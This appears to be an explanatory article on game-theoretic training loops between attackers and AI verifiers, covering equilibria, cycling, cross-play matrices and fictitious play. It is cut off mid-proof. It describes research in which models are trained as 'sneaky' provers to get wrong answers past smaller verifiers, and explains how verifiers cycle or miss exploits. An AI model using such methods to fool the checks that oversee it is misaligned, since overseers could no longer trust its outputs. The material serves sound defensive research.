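# Convergence and cycling when attackers and verifiers are trained against each other

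## The game between an attacker and a verifier

A verifier is a model or program that accepts or rejects something another system has produced, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, a piece of code, or a message to a chatbot. AI developers rely on verifiers when people don't have time to check the work themselves. Verifiers make mistakes, and an attacker is a person or model that searches for wrong or harmful outputs that the verifier accepts. To find these mistakes first, developers usually train their own attacker to fool the verifier, retrain the verifier on the successful attacks, then train the attacker against the new verifier, repeating for as many rounds as they can afford. It isn't obvious that this loop converges, or that it produces a good verifier if it does. Game theorists have studied similar loops since the early 1950s, and some of their results apply here.

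Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, ran such a loop at OpenAI on grade-school mathematics. In each round they first trained a small language model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then used reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to train a larger model, the prover, in two roles. In the helpful role, the prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, which is the attacker here, it earned reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the next round the verifier trained on a mixture of solutions from the earlier provers, and the prover then trained against the updated verifier. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, also alternate the training, but they show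 the attacker the right answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem before writing an incorrect solution.

### The three-exploit game

Treating the training loop as a game means ignoring how the models train and listing the strategies, or complete plans, that each side could end up playing. An attacker strategy is a way of producing wrong outputs. A verifier strategy is one full set of trained weights, which fixes the verdict on every possible input. The payoff is the attack success rate, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts. The payoff matrix A has a row for each attacker strategy and a column for each verifier strategy, and its entry aᵢⱼ is the success rate of attacker strategy i against verifier strategy j. The attacker's objective is to maximize this rate, and the verifier's is to minimize it.

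An invented game with three exploits is small enough to work out by hand. The verifier has three settings, counted in a circle so that 1 comes after 3. Setting j always catches exploit j, catches exploit j+1 half the time and never catches exploit j+2. The attack success rates are then:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exploit 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
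| Exploit 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The attacker's best response to setting 1 is exploit 3, which gets through every time. Its best response to setting 2 is exploit 1, and to setting 3 it is exploit 2. The verifier's best response to any exploit is the setting with the same number. So setting 1 stops exploit 1, which beats setting 2, which stops exploit 2, which beats setting 3, which stops exploit 3, which beats setting 1. Game theorists call such a game non-transitive, and no setting is the best verifier overall.

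A verifier that ran all three checks at full strength would stop every attack. One reason to rule it out is limited capacity, since it would take three checks' worth of work, twice as much as each setting uses. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately made their verifier smaller than their prover to represent people who must check systems more capable than themselves, so limited capacity is part of the problem being studied.

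The verifier also can't run all three checks at full strength because checks that catch wrong solutions reject some correct ones too. Suppose a full-strength check wrongly rejects 2% of honest solutions and a half-strength check 1%. Each setting then rejects 3% of honest solutions, while all three checks at full strength reject 6%, which is too many for an operator who will tolerate only 3%. (Without some limit of this kind, the verifier's best strategy is to reject everything, which brings the attack success rate to zero but makes the verifier useless.) Three half-strength checks would also reject 3%, but the example excludes that setting by assuming that one verifier of this size can't learn it. Real networks may or may not be limited in this way, which matters a good deal for deployment.

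### Mixed strategies, equilibrium and value

Suppose each side has to commit to a single row or column. The attacker can guarantee itself only 0, since every exploit has a setting that always catches it. The verifier cannot guarantee keeping the attacker's payoff below 1. The outcome then depends on which side reveals its choice first.

Von Neumann found the way out in the 1920s. As Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, recounts, he let each player choose probabilities instead of a strategy, and then draw the actual strategy from an urn filled in those proportions. Such a probability distribution is a mixed strategy. If the attacker plays exploit i with probability xᵢ and the verifier plays setting j with probability yⱼ, the expected attack success rate is

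xᵀAy = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ aᵢⱼ yⱼ.

If the verifier picks one of the three settings at random, with equal odds, for each case, exploit 1 succeeds at a rate of (0 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. The other two exploits also succeed at a rate of 0.5, because their rows contain the same three numbers in a different order. Knowing the odds doesn't help the attacker as long as it can't see which setting was picked. Each column also averages 0.5, so an attacker that picks among the three exploits with equal odds succeeds at a rate of 0.5 against any setting.

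That pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, a pair (x\*, y\*) from which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone:

xᵀAy\* ≤ x\*ᵀAy\* ≤ x\*ᵀAy, for every x and every y.

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of games of strategy"), proved that every game of this type with finitely many strategies has such a pair. His minimax theorem states that

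maxₓ min_y xᵀAy = min_y maxₓ xᵀAy = v.

The left side is the highest success rate that the attacker can guarantee whatever the verifier does. The middle is the lowest rate to which the verifier can hold any attacker. The left side can't exceed the middle, because when both players use the strategies that give these guarantees, the success rate must satisfy both. Proving that the two are equal is harder. Voorneveld (2024), in *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination*, does so only by eliminating unknowns one at a time from a list of linear inequalities. The proof also shows why a computer can solve any matrix game of modest size exactly by linear programming.

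The common number v is the value of the game, which here is 0.5. Some games with infinitely many strategies have no value, but a network with weights stored at finite precision has only finitely many possible settings. The theorem therefore applies to real verifiers, although the matrix is far too large to write down.

A training loop can converge perfectly and still produce a poor verifier. In the three-exploit game, half of all attacks succeed at equilibrium. Convergence means that the two sides reach v, but the available settings determine how high v is. The minimax solution is the best one can do in the worst case, which seems the right case to plan for when a verifier faces people who adapt to it. Kjeldsen mentions an old complaint that planning for the worst case makes the solution too defensive.

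### Exploitability and the duality gap

Most verifiers that come out of a training run will not be at equilibrium, so it helps to have a measure of how far off they are. Exploitability is how much better than v a best-responding opponent does against a given strategy. For a verifier mixture y and an attacker mixture x it is

- verifier: maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − v
- attacker: v − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ

where (Ay)ᵢ is the success rate of exploit i against the mixture y, and (xᵀA)ⱼ the rate at which the mixture x gets past setting j. Any single setting has exploitability 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A verifier that tosses a coin between settings 1 and 2 does better: the three exploits succeed at rates of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, so its exploitability is 0.25. The equal mixture has exploitability zero, and it is the only one that does. *Patience of Matrix Games* (2012) sets out a test for this, which the three-exploit matrix passes: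 the matrix has an inverse, and the optimal strategies that the inverse yields put some weight on every row and every column.

Add the two exploitabilities and v cancels, which leaves the duality gap:

maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ − minⱼ (xᵀA)ⱼ.

The sum of the two players' gains from switching to a best response is zero exactly at equilibrium, and computing it doesn't require knowing the value of the game. It does require both best responses, which are hard to find in practice. Terms vary, and Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of methods for very large games, that many researchers call this sum exploitability.

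### When the game is zero-sum

All of this assumes that whatever one side gains, the other loses. That holds if the attack success rate is the only payoff and the limit on rejecting honest work is a restriction on which settings the verifier may use. Liu and colleagues (2025) model attacks on language models this way, with the attacker trying to lower an expected reward and the defender trying to raise it. *MAGIC* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues' safety guarantee at equilibrium applies only to the average, so a response can be unsafe if others offset it.

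Now suppose the verifier also receives a penalty cⱼ for the honest solutions it rejects at setting j. The payoffs no longer sum to zero. But if the set of honest solutions is fixed, the attacker cannot affect this penalty, so adding it to the attacker's payoff would not change which exploit is best for the attacker. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game with entries aᵢⱼ + cⱼ, and von Neumann's theorem still applies.

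When the honest side learns too, the game mixes cooperation with opposition. Kirchner and colleagues train the helpful prover alongside the sneaky one, and the helpful prover and the verifier both gain when correct work gets through. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a similar mix of motives into a single prover that always argues for "yes", so the two players cooperate when "yes" is the true answer and are opponents when it is "no". They asked when an equilibrium of that game gives a verifier that is complete (some prover can always convince it of a true "yes") and sound (no prover can convince it of a false one). A Nash equilibrium does not guarantee this. If the verifier ignores every message, the prover has no reason to send a useful one, and if no message is useful, the verifier has no reason to start listening.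 Neither player gains by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium even though the verifier learns nothing from the prover. Anil and colleagues could rule out such cases only by fixing the order of moves.

So a theorem about zero-sum play applies to the part of training in which an attacker looks for wrong answers that the verifier accepts, but not necessarily to the part in which a helpful model and the verifier work out what a checkable answer looks like.

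### Four ways the loop can go

The loop may settle. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) proves that it can for classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. The attacker changes the input slightly to flip the label, and the defender adds a small change of its own without knowing the original. If the classifier's boundary is flat near every data point, the fast gradient method is a best response to every defence. In matrix terms, one row is at least as good for the attacker as all the others in every column, which is not true of any row in the three-exploit game. The attacker can keep playing that row and the defender needs to answer it only once, so play does not cycle. Settling did not make the classifier safe here either. On pairs of handwritten digits, the equilibrium defence raised an approximate measure of accuracy under that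 attack from 53.3% to only 71.2%.

The loop may instead cycle, with the same few exploits returning after the verifier has stopped guarding against them. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) proves that alternating best responses, where each side trains only against the other's latest version, may fail to converge even in a simple setting. The sign of a cycle is that the matrix has stopped growing. Every exploit that beats the verifier has appeared before, and a better mixture of the verifier's old settings would fix the problem.

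The attacker may also keep finding new exploits. If we add a fourth row to the three-exploit game, for an exploit that succeeds 90% of the time against every setting, the value rises from 0.5 to 0.9. No mix of the three existing settings lowers it, so the verifier needs a new one. In a finite game the attacker must eventually run out of new exploits, but for a model that reads free text, this may take far more training than any budget allows.

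Finally, the loop may stall because the attacker stops finding exploits that exist. Suppose the attacker's training only ever finds exploit 1. The verifier moves to setting 1 and the measured success rate drops to zero, even though exploit 3 would succeed every time. The records look just like those of a loop that has settled on a perfect verifier. More generally, Bighashdel and colleagues note that an approximate best response gives only a lower bound on how much a player could gain by deviating. They also cite a term that Oliehoek and colleagues proposed in 2019 for the point where a search finds no profitable deviation, a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium).

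*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports a trial in which one language model, the prover, defended wrong answers to difficult science questions before a smaller model acting as verifier. The verifier accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, the count was 18 of 198 (9.1%), a difference that chance alone could produce. The paper notes that these rates cover two particular strategies and do not estimate a bound for every adaptive prover. In both cases the prover only followed instructions, so an attacker trained against the verifier could well exceed 9.1%.

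## How alternating best responses can cycle

The simplest hardening loop is alternating best response, in which each side trains fully against only the other's latest version. In the three-exploit game, if the verifier starts at setting 1, the attacker's best response is exploit 3, which succeeds every time. The verifier then moves to setting 3, which always catches that exploit. The attacker switches to exploit 2, and the verifier moves to setting 2. The attacker then switches to exploit 1, the verifier returns to setting 1, and exploit 3 works again.

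Each patch cuts the attack success rate from 1 to 0, and the next attack raises it back to 1. A developer who logs the success rate only after patching will see 0 in every round, just as they would with a perfect verifier. But the verifier hasn't improved, because any single setting has an exploitability of 0.5, and so its exploitability is 0.5 after every patch.

Exploit 3, for example, succeeds 0% of the time right after the verifier patches it, 50% after the next patch, and 100% after the one following that. Every verifier setting has the same capacity, so guarding against a new exploit means weakening the guard against an old one. This makes the cycle easy to detect by rerunning the previous round's attack against the new verifier. The attack succeeds 50% of the time, whereas it would succeed 0% of the time if the patch had lasted.

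A cycle can also hide a worse attack. Suppose the attacker has the fourth exploit introduced earlier, which succeeds 90% of the time against every setting. The attacker never uses it, because against any single setting one of the other three exploits succeeds every time, so the developer never sees it. If the developer then notices the cycle and deploys an equal mixture of the three settings, they will expect attacks to succeed 50% of the time, but the attacker could succeed 90% of the time by using the fourth exploit.

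### A classifier that flips every round

Alternating best response can stop only at a pair of single strategies that are best responses to each other. The three-exploit game has no such pair. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loop can fail to converge even in games that have one.

Their verifier is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature xᵢ of an input by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and predicts the label y (+1 or −1) from the sign of the sum. Feature i has mean μᵢ for inputs labelled +1 and −μᵢ for inputs labelled −1, and the features are independent given the label. The attacker can shift every feature of every input by up to ε, the perturbation budget. The verifier minimizes, and the attacker maximizes,

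E[max(0, 1 − y w·x)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where x is the input after the attacker's shift. The first term penalizes inputs that land on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and the second penalizes large weights.

Against a fixed classifier, the worst shift of feature i is −yε·sign(wᵢ). The attacker pushes each feature as far as the budget allows in the direction that counts against the true label, so all inputs with that label shift in the same way. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then push its mean to zero or past it.

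Suppose a non-robust feature has mean 0.1 and the attacker's budget is 0.3. If the verifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it by −0.3 for inputs labelled +1. The mean becomes −0.2, so the verifier's best response is a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the original feature by +0.3 instead, the mean becomes 0.4, and the verifier's best response is a positive weight again, which restarts the cycle. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for any non-robust feature, a nonzero weight in one round is followed by a weight that is zero or has the opposite sign.

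Something similar could happen to a verifier that grades written solutions. Suppose correct solutions tend to be slightly longer than wrong ones, so the verifier rewards length. The attacker pads its wrong solutions, the verifier learns to penalize length, and the attacker switches to short ones. This attacker controls only the wrong solutions, but the verifier's preference still flips if the budget is more than twice the mean. With the numbers above, the wrong solutions move from −0.1 to 0.2, above the correct ones at 0.1, and in the next round they move to −0.4, well below them.

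A flipping weight would hardly matter if it were tiny, so the non-convergence theorem needs conditions that keep the weights on non-robust features large. In the theorem's data, one strong feature matches the label with probability p, and d weak features have means μⱼ between 0 and ε/2. In its simplified form the theorem requires

p < 1 − ½(σ/‖μ‖ + λ/(2‖μ‖²)) − σ/√(2λ),

where σ, which the simplified form takes to be at least 1, bounds the standard deviation of the features, and ‖μ‖ is the length of the vector of weak-feature means, which grows with d. So the strong feature must not be too reliable, and there must be many weak features and a large penalty λ. With p = 0.7 and σ = 1, the last term alone requires λ to be above 5.5.

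The proof then has three steps. First, the weak features predict poorly alone but well together, so every best response puts at least a fixed share of its squared weight on them. Second, each of those weights drops to zero or changes sign in the next round, so the distance between successive classifiers is at least as large as the weight on the weak features. Third, the total weight does not shrink toward zero, so that distance stays bounded away from zero and the classifier never converges.

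The game still has an equilibrium. In the worked example, the attacker shifts the feature by 0.1 instead of 0.3, which brings its mean to exactly zero. The feature then carries no information, so the verifier gives it zero weight. Shifting a feature with zero weight does not change the loss, so the attacker has no reason to change its shift either. Every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which ignores all the non-robust features. Alternating best response does not reach this equilibrium because any positive weight makes the attacker shift the feature by the full 0.3.

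Balcan and colleagues compared this loop with a method that avoids alternating. They put their formula for the worst shift directly into the verifier's loss, so that the verifier trains against the worst attack on its current weights. On synthetic data with 2,000 weak features and a strong feature that was right 70% of the time, the alternating loop produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean inputs and 0% on attacked ones. Training with the formula gave 70% on both, so anyone who tested only on clean data would have picked the wrong classifier. These runs used λ = 0.01, far too small for the theorem to apply, so they are evidence that the problem extends beyond the proven case.

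They also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. After ten rounds, the alternating loop was right on about 20% of attacked images, compared with about 80% for the formula. Training the verifier harder made the loop worse. With a single gradient step per round the two methods did about equally well, but one extra step lowered the alternating loop's accuracy under attack by about 10%, and two extra steps lowered it by almost 20% in all. More steps bring the verifier closer to a true best response, which in this game is the flipped classifier. (Small steps don't make a loop safe in general, since gradient training has cycles of its own.)

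The formula is available only because the classifier is linear. A developer hardening a language model has no formula for the worst attack, so they have to alternate in some way between finding attacks and training against them.

### Separating skill from cycles

Most games aren't purely cyclic. Some attackers are better than others against nearly every verifier, and it would be useful to know how much of a set of results reflects general skill and how much depends on who plays whom. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, give a way to separate the two. They write φ(v, w) for the advantage of agent v over agent w, for example v's probability of winning minus one half, so that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). A game is transitive if every agent has a rating f and

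φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

A symmetric zero-sum game is cyclic if every agent's advantage, averaged over all opponents, is zero, so that wins against some must come with losses against others. Every symmetric zero-sum game is provably the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), a paper on training language models from people's preferences, gives a short proof that φ splits into a difference of ratings and a cyclic part in exactly one way. Let f(v) be v's average result against all opponents, weighted equally. Subtracting f(v) − f(w) from φ(v, w) leaves a remainder that averages to zero for every agent, so the remainder is cyclic. The split is unique because averaging any two splits over all opponents removes their cyclic parts. Their ratings can therefore differ only by a constant, which cancels when one rating is subtracted from another.

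In a transitive game it doesn't matter which opponent an agent trains against, because any improvement against one is an equal improvement against all. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play, in which a model trains against its own latest version, similarly assumes that beating that version means beating all the earlier ones.

Their disc game shows how completely this can fail. Each agent is a point in a disc, and φ(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁. An agent's best response to any opponent other than the centre is the point on the rim a quarter turn clockwise from that opponent. Each new agent therefore beats the last by as much as possible, yet the fifth is at the same point as the first. The agent at the centre ties with everyone and is an equilibrium, but best responses never reach it, just as they never reach the zero weights in the linear classification game.

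An attacker and a verifier choose from different sets of strategies, so their game isn't symmetric, and the 2019 theorem doesn't cover it. *Consensus Multiplicative Weights Update* (2021) extends the split to any two-player game by giving each side a rating of its own. For a matrix of attack success rates this amounts to

aᵢⱼ = m + rᵢ − dⱼ + zᵢⱼ,

where m is the average of the whole matrix, rᵢ is how far exploit i's average lies above m, and dⱼ is how far setting j's average lies below it. The remainder zᵢⱼ is the cyclic part, which sums to zero along every row and column. In the three-exploit game every row and every column averages 0.5, so all the ratings are zero and the game is entirely cyclic.

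Adding the fourth exploit raises m to 0.6 and gives that exploit a rating of 0.3, while the other three have −0.1 each. The fourth exploit is 0.4 better than the others on average, but the cyclic part can add as much as 0.5 for an exploit that suits the current setting, so the attacker's best response is always one of the other three. A game with a skill component can still cycle if the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh it.

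Two things can distort this calculation, and the first is the scale used to measure advantage. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022), which applies the same kind of split to any table of pairwise results, doesn't fix that scale. Suppose success depends only on the gap in skill, through an S-shaped curve like the one behind Elo chess ratings. Then the strongest player is the best choice against every opponent and nothing cycles, but the raw success rates don't add up as the formula requires, and the leftover looks like a cyclic part. Converting each rate a to its log odds, log(a/(1 − a)), removes the leftover, but rates of exactly 0 or 1 become infinite.

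The other problem is that duplicate strategies distort the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues compare rock-paper-scissors with a version that lists scissors twice. Averaging over the enlarged table gives rock a rating of 0.25 and paper −0.25, though neither strategy has changed. A hardening run that saves many nearly identical verifiers would have the same effect.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

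Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the strategies in games people play for enjoyment can be pictured as a spinning top. Height represents a strategy's strength, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of that strength form cycles with each other. They expect only a few ways to play superbly and only a few ways to lose to everybody, but many middling strategies that counter each other, so the shape is wide in the middle and pointed at both ends.

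"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game can have a very long cycle of strategies at middling levels of skill. The proof relies on players signaling to each other through their moves. Suppose each strategy has a number, and an arbitrary table lists which number beats which. Each strategy uses its opening moves to encode its own number, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and then plays to win or to lose as the table dictates. If both players can send n bits before a win or a loss goes out of reach, this works for 2ⁿ strategies, and the table can arrange them all in one cycle.

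In Go, each player can fill the 180 points in their half of the board in any order, and that order can encode more than 1,000 bits. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Moves in tic-tac-toe can encode 5.58 bits, which is enough to represent any payoff table of 47 strategies.

Nobody plays like this, and the proof doesn't show that cycles thin out among strong players. Czarnecki and colleagues tested whether they do with data from nine games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, two board sizes of Go, two of Quoridor, a small version of Hex, and StarCraft II. For the first eight, they built 2,000 players per game from search programs of different depths, including some that tried to lose. To measure cycling, they found the equilibrium mixture of the whole payoff table, set aside every strategy with positive weight as the first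 cluster, and repeated this with the remaining strategies. A large cluster means a lot of cycling at that skill level. In all nine games, the largest clusters were at middle skill levels.

The StarCraft II evidence is weaker than the rest, as the paper acknowledges. Its table comes from 900 agents saved while training AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program. The training process taught later agents to beat earlier ones, so the table partly reflects that process as well as the game.

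They also claim that training needs a large enough population of opponents. They started with the weakest strategies and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest strategy in almost all the games. The theorem behind this is that if the population contains a whole cluster, anything that beats every member must belong to a stronger cluster. No population size prevented cycling in the disc game, while a population of one was enough in a game of pure skill.

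Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in human play, using over a billion game records from two chess servers. They sorted players into rating bands, treated each band as a single strategy, and computed the average result between each pair of bands. Clusters were largest and three-way cycles most numerous at ratings between 1300 and 1700, where most of the players also were. Training on these tables converged once the population reached about 50, roughly the size of the largest clusters.

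The chess result is less direct evidence than the number of games suggests. Each rating band averages over many people with different styles, so cycles between bands may not be cycles between styles of play. Where two bands had never met, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the result that Elo ratings predict, and Elo predictions never form cycles. Very strong and very weak players are rare, so some of the narrowing at the ends may come from the filled-in entries.

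A game between an attacker and a verifier probably doesn't have this shape. Czarnecki and colleagues found several games that don't, among them Blotto, in which each player divides a fixed number of units among several fields and tries to outnumber the opponent on as many fields as possible. In Blotto, the clusters keep growing as play gets stronger. A verifier that has to divide limited capacity among many exploits resembles a Blotto player more than a Go player. If the resemblance holds, hardening would cycle more as the verifier improves, and the population of attackers it trains against would have to keep growing. No one seems to have measured this for language-model verifiers.

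### When the loop settles

If one verifier does strictly better than every other against every attack, the defender chooses it at the first patch, the attacker responds once, and the alternation stops. Pal and Vidal's result covers the reverse case, in which one attack is a best response to every defence.

The word "strictly" matters because the loop can cycle even when a perfect verifier is available. Suppose the verifier in the three-exploit game has a fourth setting that catches all three exploits with no added drawback. This is the best setting overall, but against exploit 3 alone it only ties with setting 3, since both hold the attacker to zero. Either one is a best response to the latest attack. If each retraining happens to land on the specialized setting, the loop cycles exactly as before.

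Cycling stops if each new verifier must still catch everything the last one caught. The loop then runs out of exploits after at most three patches. A checker made of separate rules can realistically work this way if the developer adds a rule for each exploit and never deletes one, as long as the extra rules reject hardly any honest work. If each rule rejects a significant amount of honest work, as in the original game, a limit on total rejections eventually forces the verifier to drop a rule. Developers usually retrain a neural network from its previous weights, which makes old patches more likely to survive but doesn't guarantee it.

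Balcan and colleagues list several classes of games in which alternating best response converges, including the potential games that Monderer and Shapley studied in 1996. A potential game has a single function P of both players' strategies, and when one player alone changes strategy, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Every best response that improves a player's payoff therefore raises P. In a finite game P can't rise forever, so the players must eventually stop changing strategies.

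This is less help to verifiers than it sounds. If the attacker alone changes strategy, P rises by as much as the success rate a does, so a − P depends only on the verifier's strategy. If the verifier alone changes, P rises by as much as a falls, so a + P depends only on the attacker's strategy. Adding the two and halving gives

aᵢⱼ = rᵢ − dⱼ,

up to a constant, which is a game with no cyclic part. So a zero-sum game is a potential game only if the best exploit is the same against every verifier, and in that case a developer would hardly need a loop.

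### Reading a cross-play matrix

A training log normally holds two numbers per round, the success rate of the new attack before the patch and after it. To find out whether a loop is cycling, a developer can save every attacker and every verifier and test each attacker against each verifier. The result is a cross-play matrix, which researchers have published for Go programs, for example. For alternating best response on the three-exploit game it looks like this, with verifier 0 at setting 1 and each attacker trained against the verifier before it:

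| | Verifier 0 | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Verifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Attacker 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attacker 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The log contains only the entries for attacker 1 against verifiers 0 and 1, attacker 2 against verifiers 1 and 2, and so on, which alternate between 1 and 0. The rest of the table shows the cycle, because the column for verifier 3 is identical to the column for verifier 0, and the row for attacker 4 is identical to the row for attacker 1. Attacker 3 never gets anything past verifier 0, which attacker 1 beat every time, so the attackers are changing without getting stronger.

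Compare an invented loop in which both sides improve a little each round:

| | Verifier 0 | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | Verifier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Attacker 2 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Attacker 3 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Attacker 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The strongest saved attack on verifier 4 succeeds 20% of the time in this loop and 100% of the time in the cycling loop. The loops rank the other way on success after patching, which is 0.35, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 here and zero every time in the cycling loop. Success rates in this loop fall from left to right in every row, so patches last, and rise from top to bottom in every column, so each new attacker is stronger against all the verifiers.

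This gives a simple test for cycling. In a game of pure skill, the verifiers rank in the same order of strength against every attacker, even if the success rates follow an S-shaped curve. In the cycling table, the order changes from row to row. Attacker 1 does better against verifier 0 than against verifier 1, while attacker 2 does worse. Small reversals may only be noise, particularly when the attackers vary in quality from one training run to the next.

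Forgetting is harder to recognize. Suppose an old attacker's row is 1, 0, 0, 0.4, 0.7, so an attack the verifier once stopped is starting to work again. The verifier may not have had room for that defence alongside the others, or it may have lost a defence it could have kept because it was no longer trained against the attack. The matrix is consistent with both. To find out which happened, the developer can train one verifier of the same size on all the saved attacks at once, with the same limit on rejecting honest work. If it stops them all, the original loop was forgetting, and keeping the old attacks in the training data should fix it. If it can't, even with thorough training, the exploits probably compete for capacity, and the developer needs a larger verifier or a mixture.

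A cross-play matrix also covers only the attackers that someone has found. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent which appears worse than another in every respect may belong to a cycle that is only partly visible. In the cycling table, for example, verifier 2 looks better than verifier 0 after two rounds of hardening, because both saved attackers get past it less often (0.5 versus 1 for one attacker, and 0 versus 0.5 for the other). Attacker 3 reverses this ranking, since it always gets past verifier 2 and never gets past verifier 0.

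## Fictitious play, or training against the average of past opponents

Alternating best response cycles because each side answers only its opponent's latest version. In a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation, George Brown proposed that each player should answer the opponent's whole history instead. Game theorists call the procedure fictitious play. In each round the attacker picks the exploit that does best against the average of all the verifier settings so far, and the verifier picks the setting that does best against the average of all the exploits so far. If x̄ₜ and ȳₜ hold the shares of the first t rounds in which each exploit and each setting appeared, the next choices are

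i = argmaxᵢ (Aȳₜ)ᵢ and j = argminⱼ (x̄ₜᵀA)ⱼ,

and each average then moves a little toward the new choice:

x̄ₜ₊₁ = (t x̄ₜ + eᵢ)/(t + 1), ȳₜ₊₁ = (t ȳₜ + eⱼ)/(t + 1),

where eᵢ puts all its weight on exploit i, and eⱼ all its weight on setting j.

Developers often already do the verifier's half of fictitious play by pooling the attacks from every round in equal amounts and retraining the verifier on the pool. The attack success rate on the pool is the average of the rates for the separate rounds, so the verifier that minimizes it is a best response to x̄ₜ. The attacker's half is rarer because it requires training the attacker against all the saved verifiers, with a random one judging each attempt.

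In Kirchner and colleagues' loop, the verifier trains against past provers, but the prover trains against only the latest verifier. In the three-exploit game, this doesn't help the newest verifier. If the verifier starts at setting 1 and breaks ties by taking the lowest number, its settings repeat in the order 1, 3, 2, and the next attacker beats each one.

### Ten rounds of the three-exploit game

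The run looks different when both sides follow Brown's rule. They choose at the same time, the first round is exploit 1 against setting 1, and ties go to the lowest number. The last two columns describe the averages after each round.

| Round | Exploit | Setting | Best attack on the average verifier | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
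| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

After ten rounds the verifier has used its three settings 2, 5 and 3 times. The best attack on that mixture is exploit 1, which succeeds with probability 0.65. The attacker's mixture succeeds with probability at least 0.40 whatever the verifier does, so the duality gap is 0.25. The gap doesn't fall in every round, and the verifier's mixture is harder to beat after round 8 than after round 10.

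The plays never settle. If the run continues, the verifier stays on setting 1 for two rounds, setting 3 for three, setting 2 for six, setting 1 for eight and setting 3 for ten. It keeps rotating, but more slowly each time. Each setting on its own still loses every time to the right exploit. Only the average of past plays improves, because each streak takes up a smaller share of the history. The gap is 0.225 after 20 rounds and first reaches 0.1 in round 80.

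As the runs lengthen, the verifier also takes longer to patch each exploit. When the attacker switches to exploit 2 in round 4, the verifier takes two rounds to move to setting 2. When the attacker switches to exploit 3 in round 15, the verifier takes five rounds to respond, because a new attack makes up only a small part of a large pool.

Unlike alternating best response, fictitious play uses the fourth exploit, which succeeds 90% of the time against every verifier setting. After three rounds, the other exploits succeed at most 67% of the time against the average of the verifier's past settings, so the attacker picks exploit 4 in round 4.

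### Robinson's proof

Brown conjectured that the averages always approach an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. Her proof keeps a running total for each exploit of the success it would have had against all the settings so far, and one for each setting of what it would have let through. After t rounds, the highest exploit total minus the lowest setting total, D, equals t times the duality gap, so she needs to show that D grows more slowly than t.

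Cut the run into blocks of s rounds and call the largest entry of the matrix, ignoring signs, a. There are two cases:

- Every exploit and every setting was a best response at some point in the block. A total changes by at most a per round, so none can have fallen far behind since it was last in front. D is then at most 4as at the end of the block, however long the run was before.
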